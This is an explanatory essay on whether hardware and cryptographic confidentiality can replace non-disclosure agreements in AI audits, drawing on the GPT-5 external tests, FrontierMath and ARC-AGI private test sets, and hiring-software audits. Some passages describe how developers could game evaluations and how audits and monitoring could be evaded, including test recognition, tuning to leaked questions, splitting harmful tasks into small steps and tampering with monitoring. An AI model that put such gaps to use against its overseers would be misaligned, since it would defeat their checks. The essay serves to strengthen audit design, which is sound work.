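# Can technical enforcement of confidentiality replace non-disclosure agreements in AI audits?

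## What auditors and developers each need to keep secret

In an AI audit, outsiders examine an AI system or the company that develops it. They may query the model, inspect its internals, read safety records and interview staff. An assurance scheme is an organised form of audit in which independent parties check claims about an AI system or company and report to others who rely on the result, such as regulators, customers or investors.

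In an AI audit, the developer does not want competitors to obtain its model or records. The auditor needs to keep its test questions from the developer, who could train a model on them and make the score mean little. The usual solution is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to reveal or misuse information it receives and provides remedies if it does. Some researchers now propose using hardware and cryptography to prevent disclosure, and a few have tried it.

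In the outside tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, both the developer and the testers had secrets to keep. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave testers early versions of the model, some internal evaluation results and, for work on cybersecurity and biology, versions without the usual safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before it answers. The testers signed NDAs and also brought their own tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimated how long a task the model could complete, and some of the tasks it uses for such estimates are private. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks, describes labels for how public each task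 is, from fully private to having solutions online that are easy to memorise. The contributor adds that every label carries an unwritten "as far as we know", since a task's writer may have reused the idea elsewhere.

OpenAI offered testers zero data retention "where needed", meaning it promised not to store the prompts and responses that pass through its interface. Testers therefore relied on OpenAI's promise about its own servers to protect their secrets, while OpenAI had a signed contract to protect its own.

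### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the difficulty with sets. Let M be the model owner and E the evaluator, and let Iₘ and Iₑ be what each of them knows. Each has a private set, Pₘ or Pₑ, which is the part of its own information that it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, which is what it may demand from the other so that the audit can go ahead. The evaluator's required set Rₑ lies inside Iₘ, and the owner's required set Rₘ lies inside Iₑ. There is a privacy problem when one party needs something that the other wants to hide:

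Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅  or  Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅

When both overlaps contain something, the audit needs mutual privacy, which means that the developer's secrets stay hidden from the auditor and the auditor's from the developer. A double-blind evaluation aims to provide this by hiding the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) from the evaluator and the test from the developer.

The overlaps depend on the audit. The weights are nearly always in Pₘ, but they cause no conflict if the evaluator only wants to know how the model answers questions, which doesn't require them. An evaluator who wants to study how the model arrives at its answers needs white-box access, meaning access to weights and internal activations, so the weights are then in Rₑ as well. The conflict over the model's version is easier to resolve. The evaluator has to know that the model under test is the one on sale, and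 the owner may not want to reveal what changed between versions, but an arbitrary identifier for each version could satisfy both.

Next-token probabilities, which a model assigns to each possible next word fragment, fall somewhere between. They let an evaluator get reliable statistics from fewer runs, but they also let an attacker work out undisclosed features of the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues think legal agreements could plausibly cover that risk.

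Test questions are in Pₑ, but the developer can end up seeing them while checking that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds. The developer wants this assurance particularly when the model has no safeguards, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the queries, which contain the questions. This is usually how information ends up in the second overlap, even when the developer hasn't asked to see the test.

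Evaluators have reasons to hide their methods too. One is that a developer who knows them could cheat. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognised the official test from steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the machine. Auditors also have a commercial reason for secrecy. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, expect them to worry that their techniques will reach other auditors.

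One objection to keeping audit methods secret is that a developer who knows the method can help the auditor. After METR's predecessor ARC tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept the point but reply that giving the evaluator deeper access would bring many of the same benefits, though the evaluator would have to rediscover some things. Their reply seems right for tests that a developer could game, but weaker for a first exploration of an unfamiliar model, where there may be no fixed test to spoil.

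Developers have more bargaining power than auditors because most of these audits are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

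### The parts of a non-disclosure agreement

Developers and evaluators generally negotiate these contracts one by one and keep the terms confidential. Sometimes even the evaluator's name stays secret, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for a system of third-party audits. The excerpts OpenAI has published from its own agreements cover most of what an NDA normally contains.

OpenAI's definition of confidential information covers any information about its business or technology that the tester gains access to, the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. A tester's findings about an unreleased model are therefore OpenAI's confidential information from the start, and the tester needs written approval to publish them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI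 shared non-public information for it and had no right to approve the final publication. Each could still redact its own non-public information, and could leave the exercise silently before approving any of that information for release.

The tester may use the information only to perform the agreed services, and must take reasonable steps to protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) gives examples of such steps. METR staff sort information into six levels of confidentiality and refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model wrote.

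**Duration.** OpenAI's obligations end two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay covered for as long as they remain trade secrets.

The obligations do not cover information that is public through no fault of the tester, or that the tester already had, rightfully got from someone else, or developed independently. The tester may also comply with a court order if it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. Whistleblower laws also limit what an NDA can forbid.

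NDAs commonly require the recipient to return or delete the material when the work ends. OpenAI's excerpts include no such clause. Where one exists, the owner still has to enforce it, which is easier for documents and files than for what people remember.

The excerpts do not include remedies either. The two usual ones are an injunction, which is a court order to stop using or disclosing the information, and damages, which are money for the loss. An injunction is most useful before the secret has spread, while damages come afterward and require someone to estimate the harm in money.

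OpenAI's definition protects OpenAI. An auditor who wants the same protection for a test set needs a clause that binds the developer.

### Trade-secret law and reasonable measures

An NDA binds only the parties to it. Trade-secret law can also reach a competitor who never signed one, but only if the owner of the information "has taken reasonable measures to keep" it secret (U.S. Code, 2021). The secret must also be business, scientific or technical information that has economic value because others do not know it.

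Judge Richard Posner explained the reasons for this condition in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a US appeals court decision. Rockwell made printing presses and sent drawings of replacement parts to outside machine shops. It kept the originals in a vault, admitted only authorised employees, and had its 200 engineers and the machine shops sign confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell did not hold the shops to their agreement to return them, because it might order the same part again. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault when a hundred of Rockwell's drawings turned up at DEV, a competitor whose president had once worked for Rockwell. Rockwell sued, but the lower court dismissed the case because it found that Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets.

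The appeals court reversed. Posner gave three reasons why precautions matter. The stricter they are, the less likely a competitor got the information honestly. They also suggest that the secret has value, since an owner who spends little on guarding it probably does not think it is worth much. And an owner who has let a secret become public should not collect damages from one person for taking what anyone could have had. Precautions need to be reasonable, not perfect, and that depends on the costs and benefits of doing more, which a judge can seldom determine without a trial.

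Rockwell's vault and its contracts counted together, so technical measures can form part of the answer, but they may not be enough alone. In the Second Circuit's *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), a software company accused a competitor of getting into its program, Dock EnRoll, and copying how it worked. The company had restricted access to its servers, but the court still found no reasonable secrecy measures because neither Lufthansa, which licensed the program, nor the freight forwarders who used it had a contractual duty to keep its workings confidential, according to King & Spalding's *2nd Circ. Ruling Highlights Risks In Trade Secret Licenses*. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit rejects DTSA claim due to weak software licensing agreement* adds that the security measures did not protect information that any user could see.

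That last point limits how far the ruling applies to audits. Hardware can hide the weights from an auditor, a protection that Dock EnRoll's access controls did not give its functions, and a court could well accept such hardware as a reasonable measure. But an auditor always sees something, such as the model's answers or error rates. A developer with no contract covering those would be in much the same position as Turret Labs.

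### Enclaves, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so whoever operates the machine should not be able to read it. In an audit, the developer can load the weights and the auditor can load the questions, and only an agreed result comes out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* reports that the institute kept a biology dataset private and Anthropic kept the weights private. The trials so far have used small, non-production systems, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the early version let the evaluator see the model's architecture. An enclave's guarantee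 also depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the enclave to be secure.

Attestation lets a remote party check what software an enclave is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs a report containing it with a key that never leaves the chip. An auditor can compare the fingerprint with that of a program both sides have inspected, and send the test questions only if the two match. The report identifies the program but does not show that it is free of mistakes. It also does not show that the model inside is the one customers use, unless the program checks for that.

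A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. For example, a developer that has published a cryptographic fingerprint of its model's weights could prove that the model with that fingerprint scored 87% on a certain test, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof relies on mathematics, so no one has to trust a chip's maker, as they would with an enclave. But mutual privacy also requires keeping the auditor's secrets from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals for audits with such proofs and found that both assumed the developer could see the whole audit.

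### What goes in and what comes out

Input privacy hides what goes into a computation, while output privacy limits what anyone can infer from its result. An enclave provides input privacy but may provide no output privacy. If the agreed program prints the model's weights, for example, the enclave will output them. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, recommend treating AI governance as a system of information flows. This approach is useful for audits because information leaves at several points, and protecting one does not protect the others.

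Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, told a US Senate forum that the real worry about outside researchers is "collateral information leakage", meaning what they might see along the way. Input privacy addresses that worry, but a model's ordinary answers also leak information. Goyal and colleagues list attacks that need only a developer's public interface to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a cheaper copy.

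One defence is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to results so that no single person's data changes them much. The UK government's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes a project in which four outside researchers queried data about recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion. Each company set a privacy budget, a cap on how much the answers could reveal in total, and OpenMined's software enforced it automatically. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that the Dailymotion project needed no extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the raw data. This is evidence that technology can replace some legal work, but it concerns statistics about user data, where noise does little harm, whereas a safety auditor often needs to read a single alarming answer exactly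 as the model gave it.

### Preventing a leak and punishing one

An NDA penalizes people for disclosing a secret but doesn't prevent them from doing it. For the penalty to work, the owner has to notice the leak, trace it to someone and prove it. Rockwell found its drawings at DEV, a competitor, only through the legal process of a suit it brought in 1984. The second of two former employees had joined DEV about five years earlier, and even after finding the drawings, Rockwell had no direct proof of how they got there. Leaked test questions are harder still to trace, because the leak would show up as a better score, which an improved model also produces. Model weights can spread too quickly for legal action to help, since no injunction will get them back once they are on the internet.

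Technical prevention does not depend on anyone noticing a breach, and it works against people who signed nothing. But it blocks only the routes its designers thought of. Contracts and the law can also protect information an auditor remembers, which technical prevention cannot do. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction, says that information an employee has memorised may still be a trade secret. Prevention can also fail without leaving a trace, and the injured party may then have no contract to sue on.

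Most real arrangements combine technical enforcement with non-disclosure agreements. METR uses codenames and access controls to make accidental disclosures less likely, and its staff log the slips and near-misses that still happen. One can compare arrangements by asking what each actually enforces, against whom, how anyone would notice a breach, and what would happen next.

In the GPT-5 tests, the NDA required the testers to keep OpenAI's secrets and limited how they could use them. OpenAI would notice a breach if its information appeared somewhere it should not, and could then sue the tester or refuse them access to the next model. A zero data retention policy barred OpenAI from storing the testers' questions. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider can verify such a policy, so a tester might never learn of a breach. A tester who did would still need OpenAI's permission to test the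 next model.

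## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: private test questions protected by promises

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to compare AI models. Two well-known benchmarks, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI, each keep a large set of questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But the companies being tested have received many of these questions, and agreements are then the main protection.

### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

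FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number, so a computer can grade it.

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems, and Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its support. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, which drew replies from Epoch's staff, pointed out that the paper's four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

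Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of the o3 launch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote under the forum post that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder's identity or OpenAI's access to much of the dataset. Epoch later said the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are consistent if Epoch could mention a company but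 not name it. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, that the work had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab.

The contributors had signed NDAs, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or work on them in online tools such as Overleaf and Colab. The forum post's author believed that most contributors expected the questions to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. Epoch was meanwhile giving the problems to a company whose models the benchmark would measure.

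### The agreement not to train

Besiroglu said that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" with OpenAI not to train models on the materials. One commenter told him to get it in writing. One of the contributors doubted that this would help much, since nobody could say how to check OpenAI's compliance, and people often train on data without noticing. Someone replied that a written commitment would still carry more legal risk for OpenAI if, say, a whistleblower exposed a breach.

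The contributors and Epoch had confidentiality duties under signed agreements, but OpenAI's promise, which mattered most for the benchmark's validity, was oral. An oral agreement can be legally binding, but its terms are hard to prove, and the public has never seen the exact wording of this one. Putting it in writing would make a penalty more likely once someone had found a breach, but it wouldn't help anyone find one.

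A promise not to train on the problems also leaves other uses open. A developer can run a benchmark on dozens of small experimental models and keep the design changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, the design suits the test even though no question entered the training data. Some commenters thought this was the main advantage of having the problems in-house, because a company without them would get a score from Epoch only for an occasional finished model. OpenAI's public denial went further than the verbal agreement. The company said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, but outsiders could not check this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally thought the o3 score was legitimate, but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation on problems OpenAI had not seen.

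### The held-out problems

A held-out set is the part of a test that the evaluator keeps back from the developer. A model that has gained from its developer's access to the rest should do worse on the held-out part. Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that Epoch already had such a set, but Glazer said the team was still developing it. Epoch then explained that OpenAI would get the text of the 50 problems but not the solutions.

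The economist Paul Romer objected to this in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, arguing that a proper test needed problems that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance. His objection is fair, since a company with the problem statements could hire mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the solutions makes misuse slower and more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, a later expansion of exceptionally difficult problems, and withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes which benchmark material OpenAI had by the time that model appeared in 2026, and how GPT-5.4 Pro scored on each part.

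| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| Score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
| Score on held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, according to Epoch. The ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction one would expect if access had helped. But those tiers have only 53 held-out problems, so by a rough calculation the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. In Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems at least once, and that five of them were held-out. If the held-out problems are about as hard as the others, these results are evidence against a large advantage from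 access, but they could easily miss a small one.

Neither OpenAI's access to the problems nor any of these results shows that OpenAI misused them, but because of the arrangement, Epoch cannot rule out misuse.

In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338. Only 12 problems are public, which probably made the errors harder to find. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset. It has since reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra and describes the test as saturated. If that run included the held-out problems, the model must have solved nearly all of them, so OpenAI's copy of the other problems cannot explain the result.

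Epoch AI's newer *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of problems that nobody had solved. Epoch charges for access to the programs that check solutions, and commits to granting it uniformly and "not exclusively to any entity". Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. There was no solution to leak, so the test needed no promise of secrecy at the start. That advantage will shrink as people publish solutions and later models train on them. Most safety tests can't gain it at all, because the evaluator usually has to know what a bad answer looks like.

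### ARC-AGI's semi-private questions

ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. In the first two versions, a model receives a task and returns a grid, and in the third it plays unfamiliar games. AI companies are among the foundation's donors, but its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, gives sponsors no privileged access to the private questions.

The foundation still has to send questions to these companies, because their models run only on servers that they or their partners control. It therefore keeps separate sets for different levels of exposure. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks, which the foundation has sent through commercial interfaces, and 120 fully private tasks, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls "theoretically free from leakage". Only a few trusted parties can see the fully private tasks, which the foundation uses to decide the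 final scores in its competition. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on semi-private tasks, which Bucknall and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of keeping questions secret on an interface that the developer operates.

The foundation requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider it tests, and signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It can remove results, publicly announce the removal, and bar an offender from future tests. It accepts that some questions may leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so that a leak from the old one matters less.

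The foundation also turns off web search during tests because a model's queries could leak a question onto the web. Epoch allowed search in its tests of GPT-5 Pro, reasoning that the problems are not public and that looking up mathematics papers is fair. That is a reasonable rule about cheating, but it creates another way for parts of a private problem to leak.

To detect leaks, the foundation compares scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can easily train on the public tasks, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private set may have leaked as well. This warning sign is useful but ambiguous, since the gap also narrows when a model becomes good enough to solve nearly everything. A sudden jump in the score is ambiguous too, because it can come from a change in the software around the model. On the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%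 in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

For open-source entries, the foundation can run the test itself. Entrants hand over their code, and staff check that it doesn't log sensitive information or call unknown services. Companies that keep their weights secret won't agree to this.

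### Why an evaluator cannot check zero data retention

When an evaluator sends a question through a developer's interface, encryption protects it in transit, but the server has to decrypt it because the model needs readable text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary developer interfaces therefore expose an evaluator's prompts to the model's owner in plain text.

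After that, the question is on a machine that the evaluator can't inspect. The server may delete the question or copy it into a log, a backup or an error report. The evaluator gets the same answer in every case, so it can't tell from the exchange whether the promise was kept. This applies to held-out problems too. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 through OpenAI's web app and API, so OpenAI's servers processed the problem statements that Epoch was otherwise withholding, though not the solutions.

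An evaluator could plant an invented fact in a test question and check whether later models can reproduce it. This might reveal that a company had trained on the question, but only if the model had memorised that detail, and it would never reveal that an employee had read the test. Inspecting the developer's servers would reveal more, but inspectors would see only the systems they were shown, on the day they visited. Running the test inside a secure enclave, as Google and several partners did in 2026 with a Gemini model, avoids the problem by keeping the questions hidden from the developer.

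A developer can also stop offering zero data retention. Anthropic did so for its most capable class of models on 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days for its safety work, and could keep them longer during a safety investigation or where the law required it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, rather than expose its questions.

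Anthropic reversed the policy less than three months after it began, following objections from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. By then, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring misuse without retaining customers' prompts. The foundation could protect its questions in June because Anthropic had announced the retention policy. If a company had promised to delete prompts but failed to, for example because of a faulty setting, the foundation would have had no reason to withhold its questions.

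### How much a leaked test matters

Trask and colleagues cite two studies to argue that leaks are both common and harmful. Xu and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models and found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of them, both in the initial training on large amounts of text and in later training that refines a model's behaviour. Those models are now old, and the study does not show how often private tests leak. Private questions presumably leak less often, since anyone can copy a public one.

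Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates a model's score, and that the inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. This is a problem for audits of the most advanced systems, which tend to be large. The same leaked questions could raise a large model's score more than a small one's, and make the improvement from one generation to the next look bigger than it is.

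Neither finding shows that anyone cheated. Test questions can get into training data because someone put them there, or because an automated process collected them along with millions of other documents. Both may affect the score equally, but a contract works very differently in the two cases.

### Deliberate misuse and accidental leakage

A written ban on training on a private test, backed by damages or exclusion from future tests, gives anyone considering it a reason not to, because a colleague might reveal it. The ban also gives other employees a clear rule to cite. The threat is weaker when detection is unlikely, but it still affects the decision.

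An accidental leak may not involve such a choice. An engineer may reuse a log without knowing that it contains test questions, or a setting meant to exclude an evaluator's account may fail. Penalties can't deter people from something they don't know they are doing. Trask and colleagues accept that contracts and zero-logging policies have long kept outside test questions confidential, but doubt that these measures are enough to stop inadvertent leaks into later training. Many of them work for organisations that built or ran the enclave system they propose, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Such leaks are still plausible, and the FrontierMath contributor who had seen people train on data without noticing had raised the same worry.

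A contract can still reduce accidents by requiring precautions, such as restricting who can see the questions or storing them apart from training data. Another precaution is to search new training data for the test questions and remove any matches. But the developer needs a copy of the questions to do this, or at least fingerprints of them, and fingerprints of exact text miss reworded questions. A developer that has deleted everything, as promised, needs the evaluator's help to run the search.

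## Audits of hiring software and AI companies under NDAs

A benchmark run involves little more than questions and answers. In many audits, outsiders also read source code or internal documents and talk to staff, so the company risks exposing more secrets. Companies and auditors handled this risk differently in two 2020 audits of hiring software.

### pymetrics and HireVue

pymetrics, a start-up, screened job applicants for employers. Applicants played a set of games, and a model compared their play with that of the employer's best staff. The company claimed that all its models met the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline. If half of the men pass a test, for example, at least 40% of the women should pass too. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how a team of computer scientists at Northeastern University checked the claim. Four pymetrics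 employees were also authors of the paper, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors received source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, files containing the steps for building a model. Seven came from finished client projects, and pymetrics had picked five of those seven at random. The auditors took it on trust that the material was representative. They later watched an employee train and release a model, and the process matched the one they had studied. To ease the company's worries about leaks, they did all their analysis on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that pymetrics had set up in the cloud.

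The auditors also did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run, and asked its staff only general questions that would not reveal the tests. But pymetrics had set up the machine, so it could presumably have watched what the auditors did there. The auditors reported that staff respected their secrecy and did not try to learn more. They had no sure way to check this, just as an evaluator who relies on zero data retention has no sure way to check that it is followed.

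pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. It paid in full before it saw the findings, so it could not withhold money over a bad result. The contract's non-disclosure rules covered only source code, data and internal manuals. The auditors could publish everything else, including results that made pymetrics look bad, once the company had had 30 days to fix any problems in private. pymetrics could review their drafts, but they had the final say.

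The public can read most of these terms. *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about the team's work, links to the contract, the budget and a non-compete agreement in which Christo Wilson, the lead auditor, promised not to take a job with any competitor of pymetrics. The page also links to the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues. One section of the report is missing because it contained proprietary details of how pymetrics trained its models.

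The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly, and they could not get a biased model past its checks by supplying manipulated data. But before starting, they had agreed not to question the choice of rule or test combined groups such as Asian women. These limits probably restricted what the public learned more than the NDA did.

HireVue sold software that scored applicants' video interviews and their performance in games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA, a consultancy led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, audited one use of the software in a set of standard assessments for people early in their careers. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) calls the process "an extended conversation". ORCAA read documents from HireVue and interviewed its staff, one of its clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.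 HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) contrasts this with the pymetrics audit, in which the auditors examined the code.

HireVue's *Industry leadership* says the company "retained" its outside auditors, which suggests that it paid them. ORCAA's report does not mention a fee or contract terms, so readers cannot tell whether ORCAA could have published something HireVue disliked. The public got the eight-page report itself, which Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, told readers to download from HireVue.

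ORCAA concluded that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. It also wrote that it had not checked whether HireVue had made the improvements it described, and that the audit did not cover all of HireVue's algorithms. According to The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021), other auditors objected to HireVue's public statements about the audit, and one accused the company of turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing. HireVue told The Markup that it had worked with ORCAA to choose a representative use of its software. ORCAA wrote in its report that the use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had encouraged the company to choose a challenging one.

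Publishing even a short report was useful, because anyone who reads it can spot that discrepancy. But HireVue's readers, unlike readers of the pymetrics audit, cannot see what kinds of information the auditors had agreed to keep confidential.

### What AI companies show their evaluators

Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models usually see less than the pymetrics auditors did. At the start of 2026, most had only the access that ordinary users have, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research. Evaluators who got a model before its release rarely got it more than a few weeks early.

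A few organisations had gone further. METR and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether models deceive people, had run pilots with AI companies, and the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. As far as the paper's authors knew, this deeper access consisted of:

- testing through the developer's interface, including versions of models without the usual safeguards
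- the model's chain of thought
- a limited number of internal documents
- private assurances from companies about specific claims
- one interview with a member of staff.

Evaluators almost never saw training data, source code or model internals. Companies often declined to guarantee that they would not train on the evaluators' tests.

The few confidentiality terms that are public differ most on who controls publication. OpenAI's standard terms require the company's approval to publish findings about unreleased models, while the companies in METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* could redact findings but not veto their publication. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, so the public usually can't tell whether those testers are allowed to discuss their work.

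Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for income, but they also rely on voluntary access and publish little about individual tests. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, it is the most open of the institutes about its methods and findings, though what it publishes is still limited.

A 2025 case shows how an evaluator under an NDA can still tell the public something useful about secret material. METR reviewed the methods and evidence behind Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR also read an unredacted version of one of the safety documents, so it could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. The public therefore didn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word that the redactions were justified.

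### Why a company-wide audit needs people

An enclave suits a question that an agreed program can answer, such as how often a model gives dangerous advice. A company-wide audit asks whether the company as a whole keeps its risks under control, and a correct test result for one model can be misleading about that. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error, and describes four ways it can happen:

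- **The auditor tests the wrong system.** Companies have many models at once, including internal ones that may have broader permissions than the public product. The best-known model may be the safest.
- **The system changes.** A company can keep the same model but give it a new tool or relax a filter, and the earlier result may no longer apply.
- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when a larger program splits the work into many small steps.
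- **The weak point is elsewhere.** A company may protect its public interface well and its stored weights poorly. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

To avoid these errors, an auditor needs to know what systems exist, how the company uses its computing hardware, and who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Some of this is in governance records, such as release checklists and decision logs. But staff can complete a checklist without taking it seriously. Interviews can reveal that they cut corners, or that a decision was made differently from how the minutes describe it.

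The pymetrics audit found that nothing in the company's notebooks stopped a data scientist from training a model, skipping the bias check and putting the model into use. The company relied instead on a manual review, in which the data scientist completed a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second data scientist reviewed it together with the notebook. Wilson and colleagues judged that this gave reasonable assurance. Running the bias test on one finished model in an enclave would have shown whether that model passed, but not what would stop someone from releasing the next one unchecked.

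Their conclusion also needed judgement. There is no agreed formula for how much human review is enough, so the two sides could not have programmed one beforehand. An interviewer also chooses each question based on the last answer, and may discover only halfway through what the audit should examine. ORCAA's conversations led to an analysis of the roughly 5% of videos that HireVue's software set aside for a human to score. The share set aside differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates gave very short answers more often. HireVue then began scoring those answers automatically, which it said closed the gap.

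AI systems inside an enclave may take over some of the reading of confidential records. They would still have access only to the records the company had loaded, and someone would have to supply information about any decision that nobody wrote down.

Interviewed staff may be mistaken, or afraid to speak in front of a manager, and an auditor who relies too much on interviews ends up repeating the company's assurances. The pymetrics auditors were in a stronger position than ORCAA because they could check what people told them against the code.

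### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much people can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors see more and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system through its interface, some internal documents, key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
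| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Several systems, partly including their internals; safety documents and decision records; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, any process or decision, all relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties |
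| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware itself and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

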